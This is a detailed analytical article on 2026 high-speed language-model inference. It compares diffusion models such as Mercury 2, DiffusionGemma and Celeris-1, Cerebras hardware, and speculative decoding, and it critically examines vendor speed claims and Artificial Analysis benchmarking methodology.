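| 25 February 2026 | 1,196 | Artificial Analysis, copied by Atoms' *Mercury 2* (2026) |
| March 2026 | 655 | Artificial Analysis, copied by AI := Driven's *AI Model Comparison* (2026) |
| Undated | 929 | Copied by LabIndex |
| 7 June 2026 | 1,075 | Artificial Analysis, copied by MEO Advisors |

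The measured speed was a third below Inception's claim in March, but above it at launch and in June. Artificial Analysis counted speed from the first token throughout these months, so a change in that definition does not explain the swings.

The most likely cause is the endpoint itself. More customers mean larger batches and slower answers for each customer, and a provider can add chips or improve its software at any time. The content of the test requests also matters if the model takes fewer passes over predictable text. The copies don't show which of these factors applied. Live readings vary even more. Design for Online's *Inception*, an aggregator's page that refreshes every half hour, at one point listed 141 tokens per second for Mercury 2, far below 1,075, though that was a snapshot and not a controlled test.

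Reported waiting times for Mercury 2 varied even more than reported speeds. Inception gave an end-to-end time of 1.7 seconds, compared with 14.4 seconds for Gemini 3 Flash and 23.4 for Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*. In the Artificial Analysis data that Atoms copied the next day, the wait for the first token alone was 12.74 seconds. The two figures must come from different conditions. Users can set how much Mercury 2 reasons, and one of Inception's founders said that a surge in demand had slowed the public demo at launch.

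Mercury 2 also generated over four times as many tokens as comparable models. It used 69 million to complete the tests behind Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a combined score for a model's ability, while the others averaged 16 million. At 1,196 tokens per second, it would therefore take as long to finish the tests as a model that generated the average number of tokens at about 280 per second.

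It scored 33 on the index, well above the average of 17 for comparable models. It beat Claude Haiku 4.5 on GPQA, 73.6 to 67, but lost to it on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, 38.4 to 43. Inception's founder acknowledged that diffusion models did not yet match the largest autoregressive models in absolute intelligence.

### DiffusionGemma

On 10 June 2026 Google released DiffusionGemma, and this time anyone could download the weights. The model has about 26 billion weights but uses only 3.8 billion for each token, because it is a mixture of experts: it contains many specialised sub-networks and chooses a few of them each time.

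DiffusionGemma is a block diffusion model with 256 tokens per block, and every block starts as random tokens. Google's developer guide, *DiffusionGemma*, explains that the sampler can replace a token with another random one if the model loses confidence in it. Generating in blocks shortens the wait that O'Donoghue had described, because text can appear after the first 256 tokens instead of after the whole answer.

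In *DiffusionGemma*, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) reported more than 1,000 tokens per second on a single H100 and more than 700 on the RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers. NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* (2026) gives more than 1,100 on the H100, with 8-bit numbers and few simultaneous requests, and Google's technical report gives about 1,500. These figures all come from companies that built the model or sell the chips. Willison tried the model through NVIDIA's free hosted service and received 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds, or about 550 per second including network time and other overhead.

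Its speed varies with the task. The sampler allows up to 48 passes per block and stops sooner once the predictions have settled. At Google's average of 20 tokens per pass, a block takes about 13 passes. If a difficult block needed all 48 passes and each still took 13 milliseconds, the speed would fall from 1,500 tokens per second to about 400. In an extreme case from Google's guide, the standard model could not solve a Sudoku puzzle in 48 passes, while a version trained on Sudoku solved it in 12.

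DiffusionGemma is the best evidence so far of how much quality is lost by using diffusion, because it can be compared with Gemma 4 26B, an autoregressive model with the same architecture and size. DiffusionGemma did worse than Gemma 4 26B on 14 of the 15 tests that NVIDIA lists.

| Test | DiffusionGemma | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 77.6% | 82.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.2% | 82.3% |
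| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.1% | 77.1% |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1% | 88.3% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning) | 47.6% | 64.8% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 54.3% | 73.8% |
| MRCR v2 (finding details in 128,000 tokens) | 32.0% | 44.1% |

The gap is about 5 points on knowledge and 17 to 19 on the reasoning and mathematics tests. Some of it may come from differences in training, but Google recommends the ordinary Gemma 4 where quality matters most.

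In return, DiffusionGemma was between 2.5 and 6 times as fast as three related Gemma 4 models. The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise* describes a Google chart that puts it at about 1,100 tokens per second on one H100, compared with 190 to 440 for the Gemma 4 models. Those models were already using multi-token prediction, which drafts several tokens ahead to speed up generation, so the comparison is fairly demanding.

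O'Donoghue and Flennerhag say this advantage shrinks on busy cloud servers, and the cost per token can rise, because batching already uses the servers' spare arithmetic capacity. They say Apple's computers may also benefit less, because their chips have less arithmetic capacity relative to their memory speed.

### Ordinary models on special chips

Cerebras avoids the memory bottleneck by changing the hardware. Its chip is a whole silicon wafer the size of a dinner plate, which other manufacturers would cut into many chips. It has 44 gigabytes of very fast memory on the chip with the processors, so the weights never have to come from slower memory outside. The model still writes one token after another, but each pass takes far less time.

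In May 2026 Cerebras announced that it was running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 981 tokens per second, a figure Artificial Analysis verified. That was 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest cloud provider, which used ordinary graphics chips, and 23 times the median, according to VentureBeat (2026). Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights, of which it uses 32 billion for each token, so it is far larger than any model Cerebras had served at such speeds in 2024.

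For a request with 10,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, Cerebras took 5.6 seconds and Moonshot's own endpoint took 163.7 seconds. At 981 tokens per second, Cerebras generated the 500 output tokens in about half a second and spent the other five seconds reading the prompt and reasoning.

This route does not in itself reduce quality, since Cerebras kept the weights in their original 4-bit form. But it needs a lot of hardware. A trillion 4-bit weights occupy 500 gigabytes, which exceeds the capacity of eleven wafers, and Cerebras spread the model over about 20 of its systems. Requests from different users follow one another through the layers of the network, so a single customer does not tie up the hardware. Even so, the company offered the model only to selected businesses and said it could not run half a dozen other large models at the same time. James Wang, its director of product marketing,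 said its prices were in the middle to upper range of what providers with graphics chips charge.

OpenAI took the same route in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller version of its coding model that runs on Cerebras hardware. OpenAI claimed 1,000 tokens per second at launch, and nine days later its Thibault Sottiaux put the speed at more than 1,200. Users did give up quality in this case, because the model was smaller. Willison, who tests every new model by asking it to draw a pelican on a bicycle, found that the regular version was significantly slower but drew a much better pelican.

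The start-up Taalas went furthest, building a chip with one model, Llama 3.1 8B, wired into the silicon. It claimed 17,000 tokens per second. To make the model fit, Taalas compressed most of its weights to 3 or 6 bits, which made the answers worse. The model was also already a year and a half old.

MEO Advisors' copy of the Artificial Analysis speeds for 7 June did not include Kimi K2.6 or Codex-Spark, so Mercury 2's threefold lead was only over the models listed. Some customers could already buy comparable speed elsewhere.

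### Speculative decoding, step by step

The other rival approach, speculative decoding, needs no new kind of model or chip. It adds a small model, the drafter, to the large one that a customer wants to use. Like batching and diffusion, it relies on spare arithmetic capacity, which lets the large model check several tokens in hardly more time than it needs to write one.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, introduced the method at Google. Each round has four steps, which *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out clearly:

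1. The drafter writes the next few tokens, say seven.
2. The large model runs once over the text and all seven drafted tokens. For each position, it calculates how probable every possible token is, given everything before it.
3. The program goes through the drafted tokens from left to right and accepts or rejects each one.
4. At the first rejection, the program discards that token and all later ones and draws a replacement. If all seven pass, it draws an eighth token from the probabilities that the large model has already calculated.

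Every round therefore adds at least one token, and a round in which the drafter guesses well adds eight.

When a program always takes the most likely token, the rule in step 3 accepts a drafted token if the large model would have chosen the same one. The final text is therefore exactly what the large model would have written alone.

Most services pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, which takes more care. If the large model gives a drafted token probability p and the drafter gave it probability q, the program accepts it with a chance of

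min(1, p ÷ q)

It always accepts a drafted token if the large model's probability for that token, p, is at least as high as the drafter's, q. If p is lower, it sometimes rejects the token and draws a replacement from the tokens for which p is higher than q, in proportion to p − q.

Suppose the next word is a drink.

| Word | Drafter's probability (q) | Large model's probability (p) | Drafted and accepted | Added as a replacement | Total |
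|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 40% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| coffee | 50% | 30% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| milk | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

The drafter proposes "coffee" half the time, and the program accepts it with a probability of 30 ÷ 50, or 60%. The program therefore rejects "coffee" in 20% of all cases and replaces it with "tea", the only word the drafter underrated. The totals match the large model's probabilities exactly.

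The same argument works for any two sets of probabilities. For each token, accepted drafts contribute the smaller of p and q, and replacements contribute the rest of p. A poor drafter slows the process because the program rejects more of its tokens, but it cannot change how often each answer appears.

### Why diffusion has no such guarantee

A diffusion model that keeps several tokens from one pass has nothing to check them against, so it can produce "Los York", as in the earlier example with city names. With speculative decoding, the large model would calculate the probability of "York" after "Los". That probability is zero, so the program would reject "York" and draw "Angeles" or "Alamos" instead.

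Confidence thresholds and extra passes make such clashes rarer in a diffusion model, but keeping more tokens at a time to gain speed can still lower the quality of the output. In speculative decoding, the speed depends on the drafter, while the large model determines the quality.

The guarantee is only that answers follow the large model's own distribution, including its mistakes. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), who developed the method independently at DeepMind, add in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* that the guarantee holds only up to hardware rounding errors.

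Operators can also relax the rule to accept more tokens. *Efficient Adaptive Rejection Sampling for Accelerating Speculative Decoding in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a tolerance that grows when the large model is uncertain, since the strict rule then rejects many good tokens. With a tolerance of 0.1 in the drinks example, the program would accept "coffee" 70% of the time when the drafter proposed it. "Coffee" would then appear in 35% of answers, compared with 30% from the large model alone. A provider that advertises speculative decoding may therefore be changing the model's output.

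### How much faster it gets

The early speedups were useful but left models far short of 1,000 tokens per second. Leviathan and colleagues made Google's T5-XXL two to three times as fast. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues reported a speedup of 2 to 2.5 times for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights.

Chen, Liang and Liu (2026), in *DFlash*, use a formula that shows what holds the method back:

time per token = (drafting time + checking time) ÷ tokens gained per round

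The number of tokens gained depends on how often the drafter is right. If each drafted token has the same chance a of passing, and the drafter proposes K of them, the average gain is

(1 − a^(K+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

With seven drafted tokens, this gives 5.7 tokens per round at a = 0.9 but only 2.5 at a = 0.6. Drafting 15 tokens raises the first figure to 8.1 but barely changes the second, because a weak drafter rarely gets that far without an error.

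A better drafter is usually larger, and an ordinary drafter has to run once for every token it proposes, so drafting time grows with both the drafter's size and the length of its drafts. For this reason EAGLE-3, one of the best earlier methods, kept its drafter to a single layer. Chen, Liang and Liu put the practical limit for such methods at about two to three times the normal speed.

DFlash uses a diffusion model as the drafter. It fills a whole block of masks in one pass, so a longer draft takes hardly any extra time and the drafter can have five layers without becoming too slow. Diffusion models can produce tokens that clash with each other, but here the large model removes the clashes. DFlash also feeds the drafter some of the large model's internal calculations, which contain hints about the tokens to come. Without them, the speed-up was only two to three times.

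DFlash made Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 6.1 times as fast as normal on a set of mathematics problems when the program always took the most likely token, and gained 7.9 tokens per round. Random sampling reduced the speed-up to 4.8 times on the same problems, and from 5.6 to 3.6 times on competition mathematics. In tests on AMD's chips, vLLM (2026) found that the speed-up also varied with the model, the drafter, the length of the draft and the kind of request.

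### A trillion weights on eight chips

Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, used this combination on 9 June 2026, the day before Google released DiffusionGemma. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) reports more than 1,000 tokens per second, and up to about 1,200, from a model with a trillion weights on a single server with eight standard graphics chips. Three weeks earlier, VentureBeat had written that no provider using such chips came close to Cerebras. Xiaomi's figure is self-reported, whereas Artificial Analysis had verified the figure for Kimi K2.6.

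Xiaomi made the model faster in three ways. It compressed most of the weights to 4 bits, so each pass had less data to read. It used a DFlash drafter with blocks of eight tokens. It also ran the model on TileRT, which keeps one program running on the chip throughout to avoid the delays of starting many small ones.

The drafter gained 6.3 tokens per round on coding, 5.6 on mathematics and 4.3 on agent tasks, in which the model carries out a series of actions. If 1,000 tokens per second refers to coding, each round takes 6.3 milliseconds, and agent tasks would run at about 680 tokens per second with rounds of the same length. Xiaomi acknowledges that the drafter does less well on general conversation, which is harder to predict, but gives no figure for it.

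Speculative decoding preserves the output of the compressed model, so any loss of quality would come from the compression. Xiaomi compressed only the expert sub-networks, which tolerate compression best, and trained the model to cope with the lower precision. It reports overall ability "essentially on par" with the 8-bit version.

The fast service was a two-week trial for approved applicants, at three times the normal price. Xiaomi described it as roughly ten times as fast as the standard service. The standard MiMo-V2.5-Pro ranked 65th, at 46 tokens per second, in MEO Advisors' list from two days before the trial began.

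## July 2026: the launch of Celeris-1 and the company's own tests

Celeris announced Celeris-1 on 27 July 2026, seven weeks after Xiaomi began its trial. Several companies had passed 1,000 tokens per second by then. In its own main speed test, Celeris measured the new model at 1,626 tokens per second, almost five times the speed it measured for Mercury 2.

### The founders and their investor

Tom Hamer and Jesse Clark founded Celeris, according to a profile by Opper, which runs a gateway to many companies' models. They had previously built Marqo, a search company whose software turns text and images into lists of numbers, so that items with similar meanings end up close together. An online shopper can then search for clothes to wear to a summer wedding even if no one has tagged the garments that way.

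Lightspeed, which backs Celeris, had already invested in Marqo. Lightspeed (2024) wrote that Clark has a doctorate in physics and was principal scientist at the clothing retailer Stitch Fix before leading a team in Amazon's robotics AI division. Hamer had worked on databases at Amazon's cloud business.

### Release date, price and access

Sources differ on when Celeris-1 was released. Artificial Analysis lists 24 July, and Celeris's press release is dated 27 July. A third date, 22 July, circulates too.

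Celeris-1 accepts text and images and replies in text. Its context window, the most text it can handle in one request, is 131,000 tokens, or about 197 pages. As of early December, Celeris was the only company offering access to it, and the weights were not public.

Celeris-1 cost $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.70 per million output tokens, slightly less than Mercury 2 at its launch and close to the median for comparable models. Artificial Analysis also gives a blended price of $0.12, which assumes that 70% of all tokens are input the server has recently processed and stored. That implies a price of one or two cents per million tokens for stored input, which saves money for programs that repeatedly send the same long instructions.

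Customers did not pay extra for Celeris-1's speed, whereas Xiaomi charged three times its normal price. But the price doesn't show what the service costs to run. Serving each user faster usually lowers a chip's total output, and a start-up with investors' money can sell below cost while it looks for customers.

Celeris has not disclosed the model's size, the details of its architecture or the hardware it runs on, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the speed comes from diffusion. A model could reach 2,000 tokens per second by resolving 40 tokens in each 20-millisecond pass, or 10 tokens in each 5-millisecond pass. The first would suggest that the model can safely choose many tokens together, while the second might owe more to a small network or fast chips.

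### The long-form speed test

Celeris compared seven APIs, the interfaces programs use to send requests to a model. It used ten prompts of about 1,000 tokens and collected five replies to each prompt from each API, for a total of 350. It capped replies at 1,024 tokens, switched reasoning off and did not use streaming, so each reply arrived in one piece.

BenchLM, a site that compares language models, republished the company's figures in a sponsored article, so the article does not confirm them.

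| | Celeris-1 | Mercury 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median output speed | 1,626 tokens per second | 339 tokens per second | 4.8 |
| Median time per reply | 0.58 s | 3.10 s | 5.3 |

A figure of 1,664 tokens per second also circulates for Celeris-1. It is about 2% higher, too small a difference to affect the comparison.

The two ratios probably differ because the replies were not equally long. Multiplying speed by time gives about 943 tokens for a typical Celeris-1 reply and 1,051 for Mercury 2. The Mercury 2 estimate is above the cap of 1,024, so these estimates are rough. The median speed and the median time may come from different replies, and the calculation assumes that Celeris divided each reply's tokens by its full waiting time.

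Timing the whole reply suits a diffusion model because it can finish many tokens at once, so the time to the first token may be a poor guide to when the answer will be usable. A program that needs the complete answer before it can act has to wait for the last token anyway.

But these speeds are not directly comparable with those Artificial Analysis published at the time, which left out the wait for the first token. This difference is one reason Artificial Analysis found only about a twofold lead in August.

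### What could have tilted the result

Celeris wrote the prompts itself. If Celeris-1, like DiffusionGemma, needs fewer passes for predictable text, ten prompts with predictable answers would make it look faster than ten difficult ones. There is no evidence that Celeris chose its prompts for this reason, but a developer of a fast model naturally has examples on which the model does well.

Collecting five replies to each prompt helps even out temporary network delays, but it does little to reduce the effect of which tasks were chosen, since the test covers only ten.

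Celeris also relied on the token counts each provider reported. A tokenizer that cuts text into more pieces raises a model's tokens per second without producing text any faster. The model also reaches the 1,024-token cap after writing less text, which shortens the time per reply. Counting characters would have avoided both problems. Still, tokenizers would have to differ enormously to explain a fivefold gap, so tokenizer differences affect the exact ratio more than the ranking.

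Differences in traffic between the services are harder to allow for. Celeris-1's endpoint was new and probably had few customers in July, while Mercury 2 had been on sale for five months and its measured speed had already varied widely. The test fairly records how long the replies took when Celeris sent its requests, but the ratio could have been different in another week.

Repeating Celeris-1's part of the test would cost less than five cents at the listed prices, for 50 requests with 1,000 input tokens and at most 1,024 output tokens each. For a few dollars, anyone could run it with hundreds of different prompts and at several times of day, which would be much better evidence.

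Celeris also claimed that its model is 24 times faster than GPT-5. If this refers to the long-form test, GPT-5 ran at about 68 tokens per second. *Diffusion models are making the case that LLMs don't have to generate* noted that nobody had independently verified the claimed comparisons with GPT-5. It added that independent comparisons between diffusion models and the best closed autoregressive models were still rare, because research groups mostly test against open models such as LLaMA and Qwen.

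GPT-5 was already an old model for comparison. OpenAI had released it in August 2025, and by February 2026 the company was offering GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark at more than 1,000 tokens per second. The 24-fold difference from GPT-5 shows that Celeris-1 was much faster than an ordinary service, but it gives little indication of how Celeris-1 compared with the fastest alternatives a customer could buy in July.

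### The short-form test

Celeris reported a median response time of 158 milliseconds for short replies. Even if the model had started writing immediately, it could have produced only about 257 tokens in that time at 1,626 tokens per second. The result therefore depends mostly on the wait before output begins and much less on output speed.

The 158-millisecond figure is plausible given the long-form result. At the 2,158 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measured in August, 943 tokens take 0.44 seconds, which leaves 0.14 seconds of a 0.58-second reply for everything else. Adding the time to write a few dozen tokens gives about 158 milliseconds. The calculation combines medians from different tests, so it can't prove either response time, but it shows that one model could have produced all three results.

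Developers may not see such short waits in their own programs. Artificial Analysis's early December page lists a wait of 0.73 seconds for the first token alone, more than four times Celeris's figure for a complete short reply, though still well below the median of 1.94 seconds for comparable models. Prompt length, distance to the server and the number of other users can all affect the wait.

Companies that make voice assistants particularly want replies in under 200 milliseconds, because longer pauses disturb a conversation. The 158-millisecond figure excludes the time an assistant also needs to recognise speech, decide that the speaker has finished and produce a spoken answer.

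### Accuracy on MMLU-Pro

Celeris published scores on MMLU-Pro to show that the speed did not come from using a very weak model. MMLU-Pro tests broad knowledge with questions that have up to ten possible answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.9% | 18.1% |
| Celeris-1 | 75.9% | 24.1% |
| Mercury 2 | 63.7% | 36.3% |

In the company's own tests, Celeris-1 was faster than Mercury 2, the best-known commercial diffusion model, and made about a third fewer mistakes. It made about a third more mistakes than GPT-5.

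The comparison with Mercury 2 depends heavily on running the other models without reasoning. That matches Celeris-1, which cannot reason before answering, and it is the right choice for a customer who needs an immediate reply. But Inception built and sold Mercury 2 as a reasoning model. A customer who can wait a few seconds would turn reasoning on, so the 339 tokens per second and the 63.7% would not apply to them. GPT-5 users could likewise get better answers than the test shows by waiting longer.

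NVIDIA lists DiffusionGemma's MMLU-Pro score as 77.6%, 1.7 points above Celeris-1's. The two companies may have run the test differently, so the gap means little. Still, the scores suggest that Celeris-1's accuracy could be roughly matched by a model that anyone could download and run at more than 1,000 tokens per second on one H100.

Changing a diffusion model's settings can often make it faster but less accurate. The 75.9% score and the speed of 1,626 tokens per second therefore describe the same product only if Celeris used the same settings for both tests.

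A single knowledge test also covers only a small part of what customers want a model to do. Independent testers later measured Celeris-1 on a wider range of tasks.

### Do small delays add up?

Celeris's main argument for speed is that delays add up when an agent calls a model many times in a row, as in its example of a ten-step agent. At the median times in the company's long-form test, ten consecutive replies would take 5.8 seconds with Celeris-1 and 31 seconds with Mercury 2.

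Mitch Ashley, an analyst at The Futurum Group, made the same argument to Techstrong.ai. Twenty calls of three seconds each add up to a minute, which Ashley thinks no operations team would accept. At 300 milliseconds each, they take six seconds.

The arithmetic is correct, but agents rarely spend all their time waiting for a model. Between calls, they search the web, query databases, run programs or wait for a person's approval. These tools take just as long with a faster model. For a chain of n steps,

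total time = n × (model time + tool time)

The table applies this to ten steps, again with 0.58 seconds per reply for Celeris-1 and 3.10 for Mercury 2. The tool times are illustrative.

| Tool time per step | Total with Celeris-1 | Total with Mercury 2 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 s | 31.0 s | 5.3 times |
| 1 second | 15.8 s | 41.0 s | 2.6 times |
| 3 seconds | 35.8 s | 61.0 s | 1.7 times |
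| 10 seconds | 105.8 s | 131.0 s | 1.2 times |

The faster model saves 25.2 seconds in every row. That is most of the wait when there are no tools, but less than a fifth of it when each tool takes ten seconds. A coding agent that runs a long set of tests after every change would be near the bottom of the table, while a program that sorts messages or fills in forms could be near the top.

The argument is also weaker for steps that don't depend on each other, because their delays don't add up. A program can send ten independent questions at once and wait only for the slowest answer.

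Retries can use up the gain altogether. If a model gets a step right with probability a, and the program checks the result and tries again after each failure, the step takes 1 ÷ a attempts on average. Each attempt costs the model time and the tool time:

average time per step = (model time + tool time) ÷ a

With a tool that takes ten seconds to run, a fast model that replies in 0.58 seconds and succeeds 60% of the time needs an average of 17.6 seconds per step. A slower model that replies in 3.10 seconds and succeeds 90% of the time needs 14.6. Without a tool, the fast model needs about 1.0 second and the slower one 3.4. Quick retries are therefore an advantage mainly when checking the answer is also quick. The formula also assumes that the program notices every mistake. An undetected error at step two can spoil the remaining eight steps.

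Multiplying the median time by the number of calls can also underestimate how long a chain takes, because the median doesn't reflect how slow the slower half of replies are. Suppose nine calls in ten take 158 milliseconds and the tenth takes two seconds. The median is still 158 milliseconds, which gives an estimate of 1.6 seconds for ten calls. The average total is 3.4 seconds, and about two in three ten-call chains include a slow call. Developers would learn more from the average and from the time within which 95% or 99% of replies arrive.

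Prompts also usually grow along the chain, because the agent adds each result to the next prompt. An agent that starts with 1,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at every step sends 19,000 tokens at the tenth step and 100,000 across all ten steps. Celeris tested prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the length of the first prompt in this example. How much the later calls slow down depends on how well the service reuses its earlier work on the same text.

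Ashley advises setting a time limit now for each step an agent takes, while the design is still easy to change. Ashley also warns that speed is no substitute for rules about an agent's conduct: "Faster inference does not settle what agents may do." If an agent starts deleting the wrong files, a faster model leaves a supervisor less time to step in.

Celeris advises customers to use another model for long texts. Fast output saves the most time on long answers, so this advice rules out some of the work where Celeris-1's speed would help most. The model's main use is therefore short replies, especially many in a row.

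## August 2026: the ranking and the rules behind it

In August 2026, RuntimeWire reported that Artificial Analysis had measured Celeris-1 at 2,157.9 output tokens per second, the highest speed among comparable non-reasoning models. That was a third faster than in Celeris's own long-form test, even though Artificial Analysis used prompts ten times as long. But Artificial Analysis found Celeris-1 only about twice as fast as Mercury 2, compared with 4.8 times as fast in the company's test. Much of both differences probably comes from when each tester started timing.

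### Comparable models and the runner-up

Celeris-1's rivals in the ranking are non-reasoning models in the same price band, whether their weights are private or public. Artificial Analysis sets the bands at below $0.15 per million tokens, $0.15 to $1, and above $1, assuming three input tokens for every output token. For Celeris-1, that mix costs

(3 × $0.20 + $0.70) ÷ 4 = $0.325

so it belongs in the middle band. Its place depends on the assumed mix. At the blended price of $0.12 that the site listed in early December, which assumes mostly stored input, Celeris-1 would have been in the cheapest band.

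The second-place model, which Celeris-1 beat by a factor of two, was almost certainly Mercury 2. Half of Celeris-1's 2,157.9 is 1,079, and the only model close to that on the June list copied by MEO Advisors was Mercury 2, at 1,075. The next model, gpt-oss-120b, was at 358. A copy of the leaderboard from 14 August shows Mercury 2 at 1,110.

But Artificial Analysis lists Mercury 2 as a reasoning model, which puts it in a different class from Celeris-1, even though its price of $0.375 at the three-to-one mix is inside the middle band. The site compares reasoning models with models of both kinds, but non-reasoning models only with each other, so Mercury 2 is left out of the comparison on Celeris-1's page even though Celeris-1 is included on Mercury 2's. "First among comparable non-reasoning models" and "twice as fast as the next model" therefore describe different comparisons.

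Among non-reasoning models, Celeris-1 was probably much further ahead. Unless a new fast model appeared between June and August, its closest rival in that group ran at 358 tokens per second or less, so Celeris-1 was at least six times as fast. LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, which copies Artificial Analysis data, shows a similar gap for early December, under newer rules. After Celeris-1, the fastest model it labels as non-reasoning is Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at 262 tokens per second, although many models on the list have no label.

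The practical reason for the separation is that some reasoning models hide their intermediate thoughts and send only the answer. Under the August rules, the hidden thinking all came before the first token, so a model could think for ten seconds without lowering its output speed. A buyer who looked only at output speed would not have seen the delay.

### Longer prompts and a common tokenizer

In August, Artificial Analysis measured speed under version 2.2.0 of its testing method, which it introduced on 2 March 2026 and replaced in November. This version raised the default prompt length from 1,000 tokens to about 10,000. It also used a new set of prompts with more varied content and tasks, because speculative decoding makes a model's speed depend on what it is writing.

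Prompt variety matters for diffusion models too, since they may need fewer passes for predictable text. Artificial Analysis chose its prompts independently of Celeris, so its August result is better evidence of the model's speed on ordinary work than the company's own test.

The new default may also partly explain why Mercury 2's listed speed fell from 1,196 tokens per second on 25 February to 655 in March, since the switch to longer, more varied prompts came between those dates. It cannot explain all of the swings, because Mercury 2 was back at 1,075 in June under the same rules.

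A 10,000-token prompt is a demanding test for any diffusion model that cannot store its work on the prompt. Thakoor's figures for DiffusionGemma, 3.8 billion weights in use for each token and around 20 tokens per pass, give a sense of the cost. If a model like that had to reprocess 10,000 tokens each time, the arithmetic alone would take an H100 about 77 milliseconds per pass:

2 × 3.8 billion × 10,000 ÷ 990 trillion = 0.077 seconds

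At 20 tokens per pass, it would write only about 260 tokens per second. Celeris-1 was eight times as fast, which suggests that Celeris-1 stores most of its computation on the prompt, perhaps by writing in blocks. But a much smaller network or several chips working together could also produce that speed.

Artificial Analysis counted every model's output with the same OpenAI tokenizer, o200k_base, so a model could not raise its measured speed by splitting its text into smaller tokens, as it could in Celeris's test. Prices were still based on each model's own tokens, so dividing a listed price by a listed speed would have mixed two units.

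Celeris-1 and Mercury 2 may also have been tested at different temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks tokens. Unless the developer specifies otherwise, Artificial Analysis's current method sets it to 0 for non-reasoning models, which makes them pick the most likely token, and to 0.6 for reasoning models. The November list of changes does not mention temperature, so the same settings probably applied in August. Random choices reduce the gain from speculative decoding. Whether they also slow either diffusion model depends on its sampler, which neither company has described in detail.

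### A three-day median

Artificial Analysis published the median speed from the past 72 hours of tests. It tested single requests every three hours, so their listed speed summarised about 24 rounds of tests. Its *LLM Performance Leaderboard* describes two measurements a day for requests sent in parallel.

Short disturbances have little effect on a median. If a service ran at 2,000 tokens per second for two days and then dropped to 500 for six hours, only two of the 24 readings would be low and the published figure would still be 2,000. A new speed has to last for more than half the window, about a day and a half, before it becomes the published figure. A provider therefore could not have reached the top with one exceptionally fast hour.

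On 14 August, the leaderboard showed Celeris-1 at 1,592 tokens per second, down 26% from the previous reading. That figure was a median, so at least half the readings from the preceding three days must have been at or below 1,592. Mercury 2 was at 1,110, so Celeris-1's twofold lead had shrunk to 43%.

The rules had not changed, and Celeris was the only provider, so the difference must come from the service or the particular requests. As with Mercury 2's earlier swings, the cause could be more customers or a change in hardware or software. Celeris could also have changed how many tokens the model resolves in each pass.

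Later readings under the same rules were even lower. Artificial Analysis reported 1,412 in its *Celeris-1 Benchmarks y análisis de proveedores de API*, from 9 September, and 1,533 on 20 October. The August record was a real measurement, but a customer who signed up because of it would usually have got speeds about a quarter to a third lower.

### When the clock starts

Artificial Analysis measured output speed from the moment the first piece of a reply arrived. This is sensible for an autoregressive model because it separates writing speed from the initial wait, so a developer can see which one is causing a delay. It also means that a provider gains little in measured output speed from being near the test computers, which Artificial Analysis runs in one of Google's data-centre regions in the central United States.

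Diffusion models complicate this because their text can arrive in large pieces. For example, a service running DiffusionGemma could send each 256-token block when it is finished, so the first piece would contain a whole block rather than one token.

Take a hypothetical reply of 1,000 tokens in four blocks of 250, which arrive 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 and 1.00 seconds after the request. The same reply has three possible speeds:

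- If the tester counts all 1,000 tokens but only the 0.45 seconds after the first block, the speed is 2,222 tokens per second.
- If the tester leaves out both the first block's tokens and the time it took, 750 tokens arrive in 0.45 seconds, or 1,667 per second.
- Over the whole request, 1,000 tokens in 1.00 second is 1,000 per second.

The model does the same work in each case. The 2,222 figure is the hardest to defend, because it counts 250 tokens as if they took no time. The 1,667 figure correctly gives the pace between blocks. The 1,000 figure is the useful one for a program that needs the complete reply.

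Artificial Analysis's published definitions leave it unclear which of these it calculated. Its leaderboard defined output speed as tokens received "after first chunk has been received", which most plainly means leaving out the whole first block. Its general *Benchmarking Methodology* refers to tokens received after the first token. The two definitions give the same result for an autoregressive model that sends one token at a time. When a model sends blocks, subtracting only the first token still counts the other 249 in the first block, and the result is 2,220 instead of 1,667.

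If a reply has B blocks, counting the first one multiplies the measured pace by B ÷ (B − 1), so it matters more in shorter replies. The table uses the same 250-token blocks, first arrival at 0.55 seconds and gap of 0.15 seconds.

| Length of reply | First block's tokens counted, its time left out | First block left out entirely | Whole request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens (2 blocks) | 3,333 | 1,667 | 714 |
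| 1,000 tokens (4 blocks) | 2,222 | 1,667 | 1,000 |
| 5,000 tokens (20 blocks) | 1,754 | 1,667 | 1,471 |

Short replies look fastest by one measure and slowest by another. The first two measures do not work for a reply that fits in a single block, because no time passes after the first piece arrives. For services that do not send text in pieces, Artificial Analysis treated the time to receive the complete reply as the time to first token.

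Celeris has not explained how Celeris-1 sends its text, so nobody outside the company and its testers can say whether this affected the 2,157.9 figure. If the model sent its text in four blocks, as in the example, and the first block's tokens were included in the count, its pace between blocks would have been about 1,618 tokens per second. If it sends a few tokens at a time, the correction would be tiny.

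The first piece of a reply may contain a lot of text. In its own test, Celeris received complete replies of roughly 943 tokens in 0.58 seconds, while in September and October Artificial Analysis waited 0.57 to 0.59 seconds for the first piece alone. But Artificial Analysis used prompts ten times as long, and its requests may have travelled further or waited in a longer queue, so the wait could also be an ordinary delay followed by a steady stream of small pieces.

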